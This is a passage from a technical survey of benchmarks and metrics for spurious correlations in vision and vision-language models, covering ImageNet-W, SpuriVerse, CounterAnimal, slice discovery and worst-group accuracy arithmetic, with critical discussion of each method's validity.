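One replacement background can also be unusually confusing. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images only if they show the same object in the same position, then repeats the comparison with Only-FG in place of Mixed-Rand. If both comparisons agree, the result is unlikely to depend on one replacement background.

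### ImageNet-W and the carton class

Adding a cue is simpler than replacing one, because the rest of the picture can stay the same. Li and colleagues found that many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set do. A ResNet50 that scored 76% overall on the validation set recognized only 48% of the cartons.

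To make ImageNet-W, they put a transparent watermark in the middle of every validation image. Its characters repeat the Chinese word for "shortcut", which is not what the carton watermarks say, but the networks responded to it anyway. For cartons, the watermark agrees with the label, and for the other 999 classes it does not. All 19 models in the main comparison lost accuracy overall and gained it on cartons, by about 11 and 27 points on average. Some of the results, published in 2023, were:

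| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change, all classes | Change, cartons | Change in average probability of "carton" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained on ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/16), trained on ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14), zero-shot | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
| CLIP (ViT-H/14), trained on two billion web pairs, zero-shot | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 | +0.03 |
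| SWAG (ViT-H/14), fine-tuned on ImageNet | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 | +0.35 |

The overall drop in accuracy is the weaker evidence because writing across a photograph can hide part of the object, which would lower accuracy even in a model never trained on watermarked cartons. The last column suggests that this happened. The ResNet50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, but its average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.56 points. If the models' answers followed their probabilities, fewer than a third of the ResNet50's lost correct answers became "carton", and almost none of the CLIP models' did.

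However, damage to the picture cannot explain why the ResNet50's accuracy on cartons rose from 48% to 88%, because an overlay that only hid parts of the image would make cartons harder to recognize. The estimate is rough, since ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class and each one moves the score by two points, but a gain of 20 images is hard to attribute to chance.

The zero-shot CLIP models gained accuracy on cartons even though they were not trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a public collection of web images used to train some CLIP models, so the shortcut probably began on the web and reached ImageNet from there. *SwordBench* (2026) adapts the overlay for CLIP and two other models by writing the name of a different class, such as "church", across the image. Both the word's meaning and the presence of writing can then mislead a model.

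### SpuriVerse and questions about pictures

Multimodal language models give written answers to questions about pictures. Nobody has listed the cues that such a model might have learned from web data, so Yang, Lee and colleagues, in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), started with 11,225 errors that OpenAI's GPT-4o made on four multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o itself attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious correlation and proposed the cue, and two team members accepted 194 of those. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine, and a model says that the weather is rainy.

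For each accepted error, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. Stable Diffusion generated ten pictures of each scene, and people checked that they matched the descriptions. A correlation stayed in the benchmark if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the cue. This left 124 correlations, each with one original question and ten questions about the synthetic pictures that contain the cue, for a total of 1,364 questions.

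Yang and colleagues tested 15 models and also gave them 1,240 questions drawn at random from the source benchmarks. The percentages of correct answers for seven of the models were:

| Model | Original questions | Synthetic pictures with the cue | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 50.5 | 83.7 |
| o3 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 47.2 | 82.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7 | 41.2 | 76.7 |
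| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.0 | 41.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.9 | 24.0 | 75.6 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

Every model did worse than guessing on the original questions. The best score was 35.0%, though the paper's text and table disagree about which model reached it. GPT-4o was bound to score poorly because the questions were selected from those it had answered incorrectly, but the other models' low scores suggest that the same features mislead models from different companies.

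The last two columns differ by 33 to 52 points across the 15 models, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the cues. But the random questions ask different things about different pictures, so they may be easier. The proper baseline is the matched set of synthetic pictures without the cue. Yang and colleagues made those pictures and used them to select the correlations, but the results table does not give the models' scores on them.

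The selection can exaggerate a gap. With ten pictures on each side, 30 points is a difference of three pictures. If a cue has no effect and a model answers 70% of both sets correctly, chance will produce a difference that large about 11% of the time, and at least one of three independent models will show it about 29% of the time. Of the 194 candidates, 124 (64%) passed, so chance cannot account for most of them, but some may have passed by chance. The benchmark then reuses the pictures on which one of the three models did badly, which lowers that model's score.

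The synthetic pictures are also only loosely matched. Stable Diffusion generates a new scene each time, so the pictures with and without an umbrella show different people. Adding an object may make the scene more crowded, and a model could miss the sunlight for that reason, even if it doesn't associate umbrellas with rain.

Fine-tuning gives some further evidence that the models were relying on misleading features. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on synthetic pictures for some of the correlations and tested it on original questions for the others. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, while its accuracy on random questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The model may have learned to make better use of the whole scene. It may also have learned to avoid the answer suggested by the most prominent object, which would help on these questions and hurt on ordinary ones.

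### A graded series of backgrounds

The accuracy gap between a split with common backgrounds and one with unusual backgrounds depends on how unusual the latter are. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) replaced the two splits with a series in which the background is progressively less related in meaning to the object. Their benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, combines cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet classes with photographs from which they removed the original object.

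A background has no class of its own, so they gave it the class of the object that they had taken out. To measure how far apart two classes are, they used the last layer of a classifier, which holds a list of weights $u_i$ for each class $i$. Two classes are close if their lists point in similar directions:

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

They put the values of this distance on a common scale, averaged them over ten classifiers, and ranked the classes from nearest to farthest for each background. When the photograph had shown a jacamar, a tropical bird, other birds were among the nearest classes and unrelated things were among the farthest.

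Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models on 953,862 composites. Accuracy fell with distance in every model, by 9 to 19 points between the nearest 25 classes and the farthest 25, and by 14.5 points on average. A few odd pictures are less likely to explain a steady decline over many steps than a single gap. But the decline is an average over backgrounds, and on 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy rose with distance or showed no decline. Natural scenes mostly interfered with recognition, while rooms, streets and other human surroundings more often helped, and Bersch and colleagues could not establish why.

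Bersch and colleagues also tested objects and backgrounds separately. Showing only the object, on black, white or random noise, lowered the models' accuracy by about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs, and the choice among the three hardly mattered. When shown only the background, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. Some of that accuracy could come from leakage, because a neural network filled the holes left by the objects, a technique Xiao and colleagues had avoided. Bersch and colleagues supervised the filling by hand and rejected pictures in which parts of the object remained visible.

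The artefact checks are unusually thorough. They tested whether 18 properties of the composites, including the object's size, position and outline, changed with distance, and estimated how much each change could lower accuracy. The largest estimated loss was 0.4 points of the 14.5-point decline. Another check measured the jump in brightness and colour at the object's edge in a separate sample of 30,000 composites. Adjusting for this jump left the decline almost unchanged.

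Another check, for differences between the objects, changed the result more. The near and far objects on any one background are different, so the far ones may be harder. Each cut-out also appears on other backgrounds at other distances, so Bersch and colleagues could estimate a separate baseline for each cut-out and each background. With these baselines, the average decline shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points. About a third of the original decline had come from differences between the objects, but an evaluator who relied on the raw curve would have attributed all of it to the backgrounds.

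"Meaning" also has a narrow sense here. The decline reappeared when Bersch and colleagues derived distances from other image models by training new classifiers on their features, but with distances in WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, accuracy fell and then rose again. The measure therefore describes which classes image classifiers treat as similar, and people might rank the same pairs differently. Eight of the ten classifiers behind the measure were also among the models tested, which could have made the result circular. However, the 21 models from unrelated families still declined by 13.3 points on average, against 15.4 for those eight.

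### Visible seams and concealing backgrounds

Mixed-Same cancels the effects of pasting by giving both splits the same flaws. Karl Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, instead measured those effects for each classifier by pasting each of 800 objects back onto its own photograph. He excluded from the analysis any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than eight. Of the 20 classifiers reserved for the final test, 18 passed with the first set of photographs and 14 with a new set, so pasting alone can shift some models' accuracy by more than a percentage point.

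A classifier can pass this check and still be affected by pasting. The check measures only the net change, so ten new errors and ten new correct answers would cancel out. It is also milder than the test it is meant to validate, because a thin rim of old scenery around a car is nearly invisible against the car's own street but obvious against clouds.

Karl Li assigned eight kinds of object to eight kinds of background, one to each. He used half of his 40 classifiers to search for the assignment that lowered accuracy most. On new photographs, the 14 qualifying classifiers from the other half averaged 43.7% with that assignment and 50.3% with random ones. Every assignment uses the same objects and backgrounds, so the 6.6-point difference must come from how they are combined. Two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, account for most of it.

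A background can lower accuracy even when it matches the model's associations, as a comparison with the same objects on plain grey shows. For the 20 classifiers used to choose the assignment, accuracy on airplanes was only 4 points lower on clouds than on grey, but 51 points lower on buildings and 30 points lower on snow. Snow is often about as plain as cloud, so the missing association with the sky is probably part of the reason. Accuracy on horses fell 9 points on grass, where photographs usually show them, and only 3 on clouds. An association between horses and grass would predict the opposite, so something else about grass must make those horses harder to recognize, perhaps its texture or the way it blends with their outline.

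## Splits found in ordinary photographs

Ordinary photographs don't come with a list of cues to split them by, as they would if someone had planted the correlations. An evaluator first has to find out which backgrounds or objects accompany which labels, and whether models respond to them. SpuriVerse, for example, starts from a model's errors, but a split built from those errors will show an accuracy gap for that model whatever caused the errors.

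### CounterAnimal

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs for testing models like CLIP. They argued that most existing tests target shortcuts learned by models trained on ImageNet, and that a model trained on web data may have learned different ones.

They took animal names from ImageNet's classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a platform for sharing wildlife sightings. They then manually removed photographs that had damaged pixels, showed the wrong animal or animals of several classes, or showed an animal that was largely hidden or did not fill most of the picture. They labelled each remaining background with one of 14 words, such as "snow", "grass", "water", "sky" or "human" (for a beetle on someone's hand), and dropped photographs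 that were hard to label. The words overlap somewhat, since the list includes both "ground" and "earth".

The last step creates the splits. Wang, Lin and colleagues showed the photographs to one CLIP model, a vision transformer of the type ViT-B/32 trained on LAION400M, which has 400 million image-text pairs. The model had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names, each in the sentence "A photo of" followed by the name. Writing $\mathrm{Acc}(c,b)$ for its accuracy on animal $c$ against background $b$, they picked two backgrounds for each animal:

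$$b_c^{\text{easy}} = \arg\max_b \mathrm{Acc}(c,b), \qquad b_c^{\text{hard}} = \arg\min_b \mathrm{Acc}(c,b)$$

They kept an animal only if the two accuracies differed by more than five percentage points, and discarded its photographs on all other backgrounds. This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. For five of the animals, the percentages of correct answers on easy and hard photographs were:

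| Animal | Easy background | Hard background | Selecting model | Same architecture, trained on LAION2B | Same architecture, trained by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice bear | Snow | Grass | 97.62 / 70.91 | 96.03 / 76.36 | 100.00 / 93.64 |
| Vulture | Sky | Tree | 87.76 / 41.84 | 75.51 / 55.10 | 61.22 / 38.78 |
| Dung beetle | Earth | Human | 56.92 / 17.02 | 64.62 / 34.04 | 56.92 / 25.53 |
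| Water snake | Water | Ground | 68.87 / 1.23 | 71.52 / 15.95 | 72.85 / 8.59 |
| Beaver | Water | Grass | 84.47 / 67.00 | 72.82 / 69.00 | 71.84 / 71.00 |

"Ice bear" is ImageNet's name for the polar bear. The selecting model has its largest drop on the water snake, whose name includes its easy background. CLIP may be matching the word "water" to the water in the picture. The original UrbanCars class names had the same problem.

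The two groups were originally named "common" and "counter", and later "easy" and "hard". The newer names fit better because the last step sorts photographs by a model's accuracy rather than by how often an animal appears on a background. To treat the difference as a split gap, an evaluator also has to know that the easy background is the usual one.

Wang, Lin and colleagues checked this with a search tool for LAION-5B, a larger collection of web images. They counted the backgrounds in the 100 images that best matched each animal's name. The easy background was more frequent for about four fifths of the 44 animals listed. Ice bears, for example, appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. Some counts are too small to mean much, such as one flamingo on water and none against the sky. For a few animals, the harder background was more frequent. Arctic foxes appeared on grass 26 times and on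 snow 23 times, yet the selecting model was 41 points less accurate on grass. A rare background can't explain that drop, but the fox's coat might, since it is white in winter and brown in summer.

### What the selecting model adds to the gap

The CLIP model that chose the backgrounds has a larger drop than any other CLIP model tested on CounterAnimal. To find out how much the choice of model matters, Wang, Lin and colleagues repeated the procedure with a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and called the result CounterAnimal-I. They also tested the CLIP models on the original photographs with 80 differently worded descriptions of each class, averaged together, in place of the single sentence. The drops from easy to hard, averaged over classes, were as follows, in percentage points:

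| Model | CounterAnimal, one description | CounterAnimal, 80 descriptions | CounterAnimal-I, one description |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION400M (selected CounterAnimal) | 30.18 | 23.46 | 19.71 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION2B | 24.20 | 20.25 | 19.73 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 23.51 | 20.12 | 19.84 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, DataComp1B | 22.22 | 16.77 | 19.60 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet (selected CounterAnimal-I) | 15.37 | not applicable | 27.74 |

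The CLIP model used to select CounterAnimal's splits, which was trained on LAION400M, has a drop 6 to 8 points larger than those of the three other models with the same architecture. Worse training data is an unlikely explanation, because the four models' drops on CounterAnimal-I are within a quarter of a point of each other. The ResNet50 used to select CounterAnimal-I has a drop of 27.74 points there, compared with 22.9 to 24.8 for three other ResNets trained on ImageNet. Some of a selecting model's drop therefore comes from the selection itself, because the best and worst of several scores will differ even when the backgrounds have no effect.

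Wang, Lin and colleagues concluded that their selection had mainly overfitted the wording of the description, not the particular model. Their results only partly support this. With 80 descriptions, the selecting model's drop shrank by 6.7 points and the other three models' drops shrank by 3.4 to 5.5 points, but the selecting model's drop was still the largest.

In the beaver class, the model used to choose the backgrounds lost 17 points when the beaver was on grass, while the two other models in the table lost fewer than four. Two more CLIP models trained on LAION400M did better on the hard photographs, one of them by 9 points. Wang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may have overfitted in such cases. Choosing the backgrounds on half of the photographs and scoring the model on the other half would prevent this.

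Wang, Lin and colleagues also report that the two selecting models pick out very different spurious features, and that CLIP models can look more robust than ImageNet models when an ImageNet model does the selecting. Of the nine animals whose backgrounds the paper lists in both versions, eight have the same easy background, and the differences are mostly in the hard one. The ostrich, for example, is easiest to recognize on the ground in both versions, but hardest on water in one and on rock in the other. So for most of these animals, both models do best on the same background, either because they learned from similar photographs or because the animals are clearer there.

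The gap nevertheless remains for models that took no part in the selection, and it is more than 20 points for the three other ViT-B/32 models. CounterAnimal was still in use in 2026, when *SwordBench* included it among four labelled datasets for testing methods that remove a concept from a model's internal representation.

### Ranking the photographs within a class

People had to label the background of every photograph in CounterAnimal. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) needed a person to look at only a handful of photographs per class, because it used the inner workings of one trained network to detect the cues.

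Each node in the next-to-last layer of an image classifier responds to some visual pattern, and the classifier's score for a class is a weighted sum of these responses. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues took the five nodes that contributed most to the score. People then looked at the five images in the class that activated each node most strongly, with heatmaps of the region responsible, and judged whether the pattern was part of the object or only accompanied it. The same pattern can be judged differently in different classes. For example, one node responds to flowers, which are essential to a daisy but spurious for a monarch butterfly. The network was trained with *adversarial training*, which trains a model to withstand small deliberate changes to an image and also makes such heatmaps easier to interpret.

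Of the 5,000 pairs of class and node, people judged 630 to be spurious, spread over 357 classes. These nodes then served as cue detectors. If $S(c)$ is the set of spurious nodes for class $c$, and $r_i(x)$ is the response of node $i$ to image $x$, the image's *spuriosity* is

$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

where $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that node's responses over the class. Dividing by the standard deviation stops a node with large numbers from dominating the average. Sorting the otters by this score puts otters in rippling water at the top and otters on land at the bottom. The gap for the class is a model's accuracy on the top images minus its accuracy on the bottom ones.

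The average can hide differences between cues. Suppose a class has two spurious nodes. An image that scores 2 on the first and −1 on the second has a spuriosity of 0.5, and so does an image that scores 0.5 on both. To find out which cue a model depends on, an evaluator would have to sort the images by one node at a time.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues tested the rankings by checking whether the heatmaps highlighted the same cue throughout the fifth of the images that activated a node most, which held for 95.3% of the pairs. They also applied the method to Waterbirds, where the spurious cue is known, by training only a new final layer on top of the fixed network. Some of the nodes that layer relied on responded entirely to backgrounds, and the lowest-ranked waterbirds were the ones on land. On CelebA, nodes that mattered for hair colour responded to faces, and the people in the top-ranked images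 appeared to be of one race and those in the bottom-ranked images of another, which the usual splits by gender would not have revealed.

These checks test whether the ranking finds the cue, but they do not establish that the top and bottom images are otherwise alike. All 89 models that Wang, Moayeri and colleagues tested did worse on the low-ranked images, and the gaps tended to be large in the same classes across models. They inferred that a model's biases depend much more on its training data than on how it was trained. But one would also expect this pattern if the low-ranked photographs in some classes were harder for every model regardless of the cue.

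In some classes the gap was negative, meaning that models did worse when the cue was strongly present. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to cues that are associated even more strongly with another class. Many of the high-ranked photographs in these classes had a wrong label or contained several objects. A gap near zero is weak evidence that a model does not use a cue, because the cue may raise accuracy on some photographs and lower it on others.

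### Slice discovery

In both of these methods, people decide what the backgrounds or patterns are. *Slice discovery* methods instead search for groups of images, called slices, on which a model does badly, without using any attribute labels. *Domino* (2022) states the problem formally. The input is a trained classifier and labelled images, and the output is a set of functions $\psi^{(j)}(x, y)$, each of which returns 1 if image $x$ with label $y$ belongs to slice $j$ and 0 otherwise. A slice should be coherent, meaning it captures a concept familiar to an expert in the subject.

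*Domino* gives the example of a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so X-rays of collapsed lungs usually also show a drain. A successful method would return one slice of normal X-rays with drains and another of collapsed lungs without them. If someone had labelled the drains, an evaluator would have defined these same two minority groups in advance.

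*Slicing Through Bias* (2024), which applies such methods to medical images, describes the steps most of them share. The methods turn each image into a list of numbers, sometimes shorten the list, group similar images with a clustering algorithm, and rank the groups by the model's accuracy on them. The numbers most often come from the next-to-last layer of the model under test. Newer methods use CLIP instead, because it can also match each group with a description in words. The source of the numbers affects what a method can find. For example, if images of a drain and images of a wire get nearly the same numbers, clustering is unlikely to separate them.

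When a method groups images before describing them, the images in a group may have nothing in common that anyone can name. *HiBug2* (2025) calls this approach "slice-then-tag" and cites several studies in which it often produced incoherent groups. *HiBug2* and its predecessor, HiBug, instead use a multimodal model to tag every image with visual attributes, then form groups from the tags. Each group therefore comes with a description, but these methods cannot form a group based on a cue that the tagging model never mentions.

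People can also guide the search. *VLSlice* (Slyman, Kahng and Lee, 2023) is an interactive tool that helps users search unlabelled images for groups that are visually coherent and that an image-text model treats alike. In a study with 22 participants, people could quickly assemble varied and highly coherent groups.

Slices are hard to validate because low accuracy alone is little evidence that the images in a slice have anything in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) had people evaluate the output of two slice-discovery algorithms. It counts a slice as successful only if the slice corresponds to a single coherent group and the model is less accurate on that group than on the data as a whole. The study's baseline was a random sample of misclassified images. The model's accuracy on such a sample is zero, lower than on almost any real slice, but the images are unlikely to share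 a cue.

For a convincing check, the evaluator would therefore describe the slice, for example as "normal X-rays with chest drains", and measure accuracy on new images that fit the description. This gives them only the harder split, so they also need normal X-rays without drains to calculate a gap. They can attribute that gap to the drains only if the two groups of patients are otherwise similar. Patients with drains are probably sicker, and their X-rays may be harder to read for that reason.

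### Associations without a classification task

Slice discovery depends on errors, so it needs a task with right answers. People also use image-text models for search, where a query such as "person" ranks a collection of photographs and no single ranking is correct. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for spurious associations in such rankings. For example, if every photograph in a collection shows a person but the smiling people rank first, this suggests that the model associates "person" with smiling.

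Their method starts by captioning every image with one model and extracting objects and descriptions, such as "white shirt" or "smiling", from the captions with another. It merges terms with the same meaning and discards those that occur fewer than ten times. The model under test then ranks the images for the query. For each term $e$, the method compares how often the term appears among the $k$ highest-ranked images and in the whole collection:

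$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top-}k}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

Parent and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by resampling the images 1,000 times and report only terms whose 95% interval excludes zero. By default, they also require a shift of at least five percentage points. For the query "person" on FairFace, a collection of faces, the model AIMv2 ranked Asian women, Asian men and smiling people disproportionately high, with shifts of 18.7, 16.9 and 12.3 points respectively.

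A captioning model makes mistakes, and it may have biases of its own. Parent and colleagues show that these need not change the direction of the result. If the captioner mentions a term in a share $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't, the expected shift is

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}(e) = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}(e)$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a true shift of 20 points would appear as 10 points, but with the right sign. The derivation assumes that both error rates are the same among the highest-ranked images as in the whole collection, which may not be true. Suppose half of the people smile in both sets, but the captioner detects 80% of the smiles in the highest-ranked photographs and 60% of those overall, perhaps because the model under test ranks clear close-ups higher. Smiling would then appear over-represented by 10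 points with no true shift. Parent and colleagues got similar labels from two other captioning models, though all three might miss the same smiles.

Their other checks differ in strength:

- They applied the significant terms from FairFace to UTKFace, another collection of faces. For 14 of 15 combinations of term and model, the shift had the same sign. Agreement on the sign is a lenient standard, since one shift of 6.1 points for "shirt" shrank to 0.4, but it is some evidence that the associations belong to the models and not to one collection.
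- On Waterbirds, the method extracted terms such as "water", "ocean" and "trees" from the test images. This shows that the captions mention backgrounds. Half the test birds are on water and half on land, so these words would be common whatever the model under test had learned.
- They used the 16 terms with the largest shifts to predict which images a CLIP model would rank in the top 5%. On average, the predictor gave a top image a higher score than another image in 93% of random pairs. For jewellery the figure was also 93%, compared with 80% for the best of four baselines adapted from earlier methods, including *Domino*. With only two terms it was 56%, little better than chance.

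The last result shows that the terms describe the ranking well, but a term can do so without being a spurious cue. A model may rank rings above bracelets for "jewellery" because rings are better examples of it. Parent and colleagues leave it to people to judge which cues are spurious. Their method also measures a difference in how often a cue appears rather than an accuracy gap between splits, so an evaluator would still have to build splits from a cue the method found, such as smiling.

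### Detected cues and MM-SpuBench

A detector can label the cue as well. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a training method called PURGE and tests it on everyday photographs from the MSCOCO collection. In one version, a language model suggests cues that often accompany an object, and a detector that accepts descriptions in words finds them in the photographs. Crossing the presence of the object with the presence of the cue gives four groups. Before the new training, three multimodal models had the following accuracies:

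| Model | All photographs | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.4% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8% | 47.5% |

If the question is whether the object is in the picture, guessing would score 50%, so all three did worse than guessing on some group. This could happen even if the models ignored the cue, because a model that tends to answer "no" will do badly on every photograph that contains the object, with or without its usual surroundings. Photographs that lack the object provide a better test, since a model that relies on the cue should answer "yes" more often when the cue is present. In a separate test, an untreated model reported the object in 56% of the photographs that contained the cue but not the object. The rate for photographs with neither would show how much of this the cue explains.

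*MM-SpuBench* (2024) tests multimodal models on questions about pictures in which something other than the object may suggest the wrong answer. It covers nine kinds of cue: background, texture, co-occurring objects, relative size, colour, orientation, lighting, perspective and shape. The 2026 paper on PURGE gives overall scores of 59.7% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, 73.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 60.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. These scores have no counterparts for questions in which the cue agrees with the right answer, so they can't be used to calculate a gap between splits.

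The missing counterpart makes the scores hard to interpret. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B differ by almost 14 points on *MM-SpuBench*, but they scored 79.1% and 79.9% on a set of questions from another benchmark, POPE, about whether an object is in a picture. A general weakness in recognizing objects is therefore less likely to explain the gap, but it could still come from reliance on cues or from trouble with the kind of question used in *MM-SpuBench*.

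Scores after PURGE training are ambiguous in the same way. LLaVA's accuracy on *MM-SpuBench* rose from 59.7% to 71.9% in one of the paper's tables and to 78.3% in another, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In the second table, 464 of the 2,400 answers changed from wrong to right and only 18 from right to wrong. The model may have stopped following the cues, or it may have become better at recognizing objects in any surroundings. If it has stopped following the cues, its accuracy should rise much less, or even fall, on questions where the cue supports the right answer.

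## Computing the scores and their uncertainty

Once a model has labelled every test image, the evaluator has a count of right answers for each group. Researchers condense these counts into one or two scores, and different scores can give different verdicts on the same model. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, published the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP on each group of the Waterbirds test images. The figures are too old to describe current models, but they make a good arithmetic example:

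| Group | CLIP's accuracy | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.1% | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 90.5% | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on water | 88.3% | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on land | 70.1% | 56 | 642 |

The averages depend on the image counts. *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) lists the same counts. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) gives 2,225 for each group of test landbirds. This is probably a misprint, since only 2,255 gives the correct total of 5,794.

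### The formulas

For a group $g$ with $n_g$ images, let $c_i$ be 1 if the model labels image $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. The *group accuracy* and the *worst-group accuracy* (WGA) are

$$\mathrm{Acc}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} c_i, \qquad \mathrm{WGA} = \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g$$

CLIP's WGA is 70.1%, its accuracy on waterbirds on land.

The other scores compare images where the cue agrees with the label (+) and images where it does not (−). Write $\mathrm{Acc}_y^{+}$ and $\mathrm{Acc}_y^{-}$ for the accuracy on the two kinds of image within class $y$, and $n_y^{+}$ and $n_y^{-}$ for the numbers of images. The *split gap* pools the classes before it compares the two sides:

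$$\text{split gap} = \frac{\sum_y n_y^{+}\,\mathrm{Acc}_y^{+}}{\sum_y n_y^{+}} - \frac{\sum_y n_y^{-}\,\mathrm{Acc}_y^{-}}{\sum_y n_y^{-}}$$

The *alignment gap* compares the two sides within each class and then averages over the $|Y|$ classes:

$$\text{alignment gap} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_y \left(\mathrm{Acc}_y^{+} - \mathrm{Acc}_y^{-}\right)$$

CLIP scored 96.7% on the test images with the usual background and 86.0% on the rest, a split gap of 10.7 points. Its accuracy fell by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 points for landbirds, so the alignment gap is (18.2 + 8.6)/2 = 13.4 points. The split gap is smaller because landbirds, which have the smaller drop, make up more than three quarters of the test images.

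On Waterbirds the two gaps differ only in how they weight the classes, because each split contains the same mix of birds. On CelebA the mix differs between splits, with blond people making up 25% of the test images where gender agrees with the usual association (blond women and dark-haired men) but only 2% of the others. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of blond people and 98% of dark-haired people, whatever their gender. Its alignment gap would be zero, because gender has no effect on its accuracy, but it would score 93.5% on the first split and 97.7% on the second, giving a split gap of −4.1 points.

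The alignment gap can also cancel a difference in difficulty between the backgrounds. Suppose a matching background adds $r$ points of accuracy and water makes every bird $d$ points easier to recognize than land does. The drop is then $r + d$ for waterbirds and $r - d$ for landbirds, and their average is $r$. CLIP's figures would give $r = 13.4$ and $d = 4.8$. The cancellation is exact only if water helps both classes by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one group is already at 99.1% and can barely improve.

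Differences in percentage points also look small when accuracy is close to 100%. CLIP's accuracy fell by fewer points on landbirds than on waterbirds, but its error rate rose more than tenfold on landbirds, from 0.9% to 9.5%, compared with a rise from 11.7% to 29.9% on waterbirds. An evaluator who compared the relative increases in error rate would conclude that the background matters more for landbirds.

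Zheng and colleagues use a ratio of accuracies for this kind of comparison. For a class $y$ and an attribute $a$, such as "ocean", they compare a classifier's accuracy on the training images of that class with and without the attribute:

$$\gamma(y,a) = \tanh\left(\left|\log\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(y, \text{with } a)}{\mathrm{Acc}(y, \text{without } a)}\right|\right)$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. CLIP's test accuracies would give scores of 0.23 for waterbirds and water and 0.09 for landbirds and land. A 10-point gap produces a higher score when the accuracies are low. Accuracies of 20% and 10% give 0.60, while 90% and 80% give 0.12. Because the formula takes an absolute value, the score is the same whether the attribute helps or hurts. Zheng and colleagues use it to find attributes that a classifier may depend on, so the direction matters less than it would in a test of one suspected cue.

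### Three averages for one model

An average over groups needs a weight $w_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_w = \sum_g w_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g$$

Papers on Waterbirds use different weights under the same name. LaBonte and colleagues, like Sagawa and colleagues, use each group's share of the training images. Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin (2024), in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations*, give every group the same weight. Dividing all right answers by all test images, as most software does by default, weights the groups by their shares of the test partition. For CLIP the three results are:

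| Weights | Average accuracy | Average minus WGA |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the training images | 96.1% | 26.0 |
| Shares of the test images | 91.3% | 21.2 |
| Equal | 87.0% | 16.9 |

The first and last averages differ by 9 points, although the model and its answers are the same. Weighting by training shares estimates accuracy on new images with the same imbalance as the training partition. That estimate makes sense for a network trained on those images, but zero-shot CLIP was not, so there is no particular reason to base its weights on the 95% rule for backgrounds. Equal weights avoid the choice but can still hide a failure. A model that is perfect on three groups and always wrong on the fourth has an equal-weight average of 75%.

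The test groups in the standard partitions of Waterbirds and CelebA are not equal in size, although Mitchell and colleagues also describe them as balanced. One CelebA group has 9,767 images and another has 180. This imbalance does not bias an equal-weight average, but the average gives the score on the 180 images, including its chance error, as much weight as the score on the 9,767.

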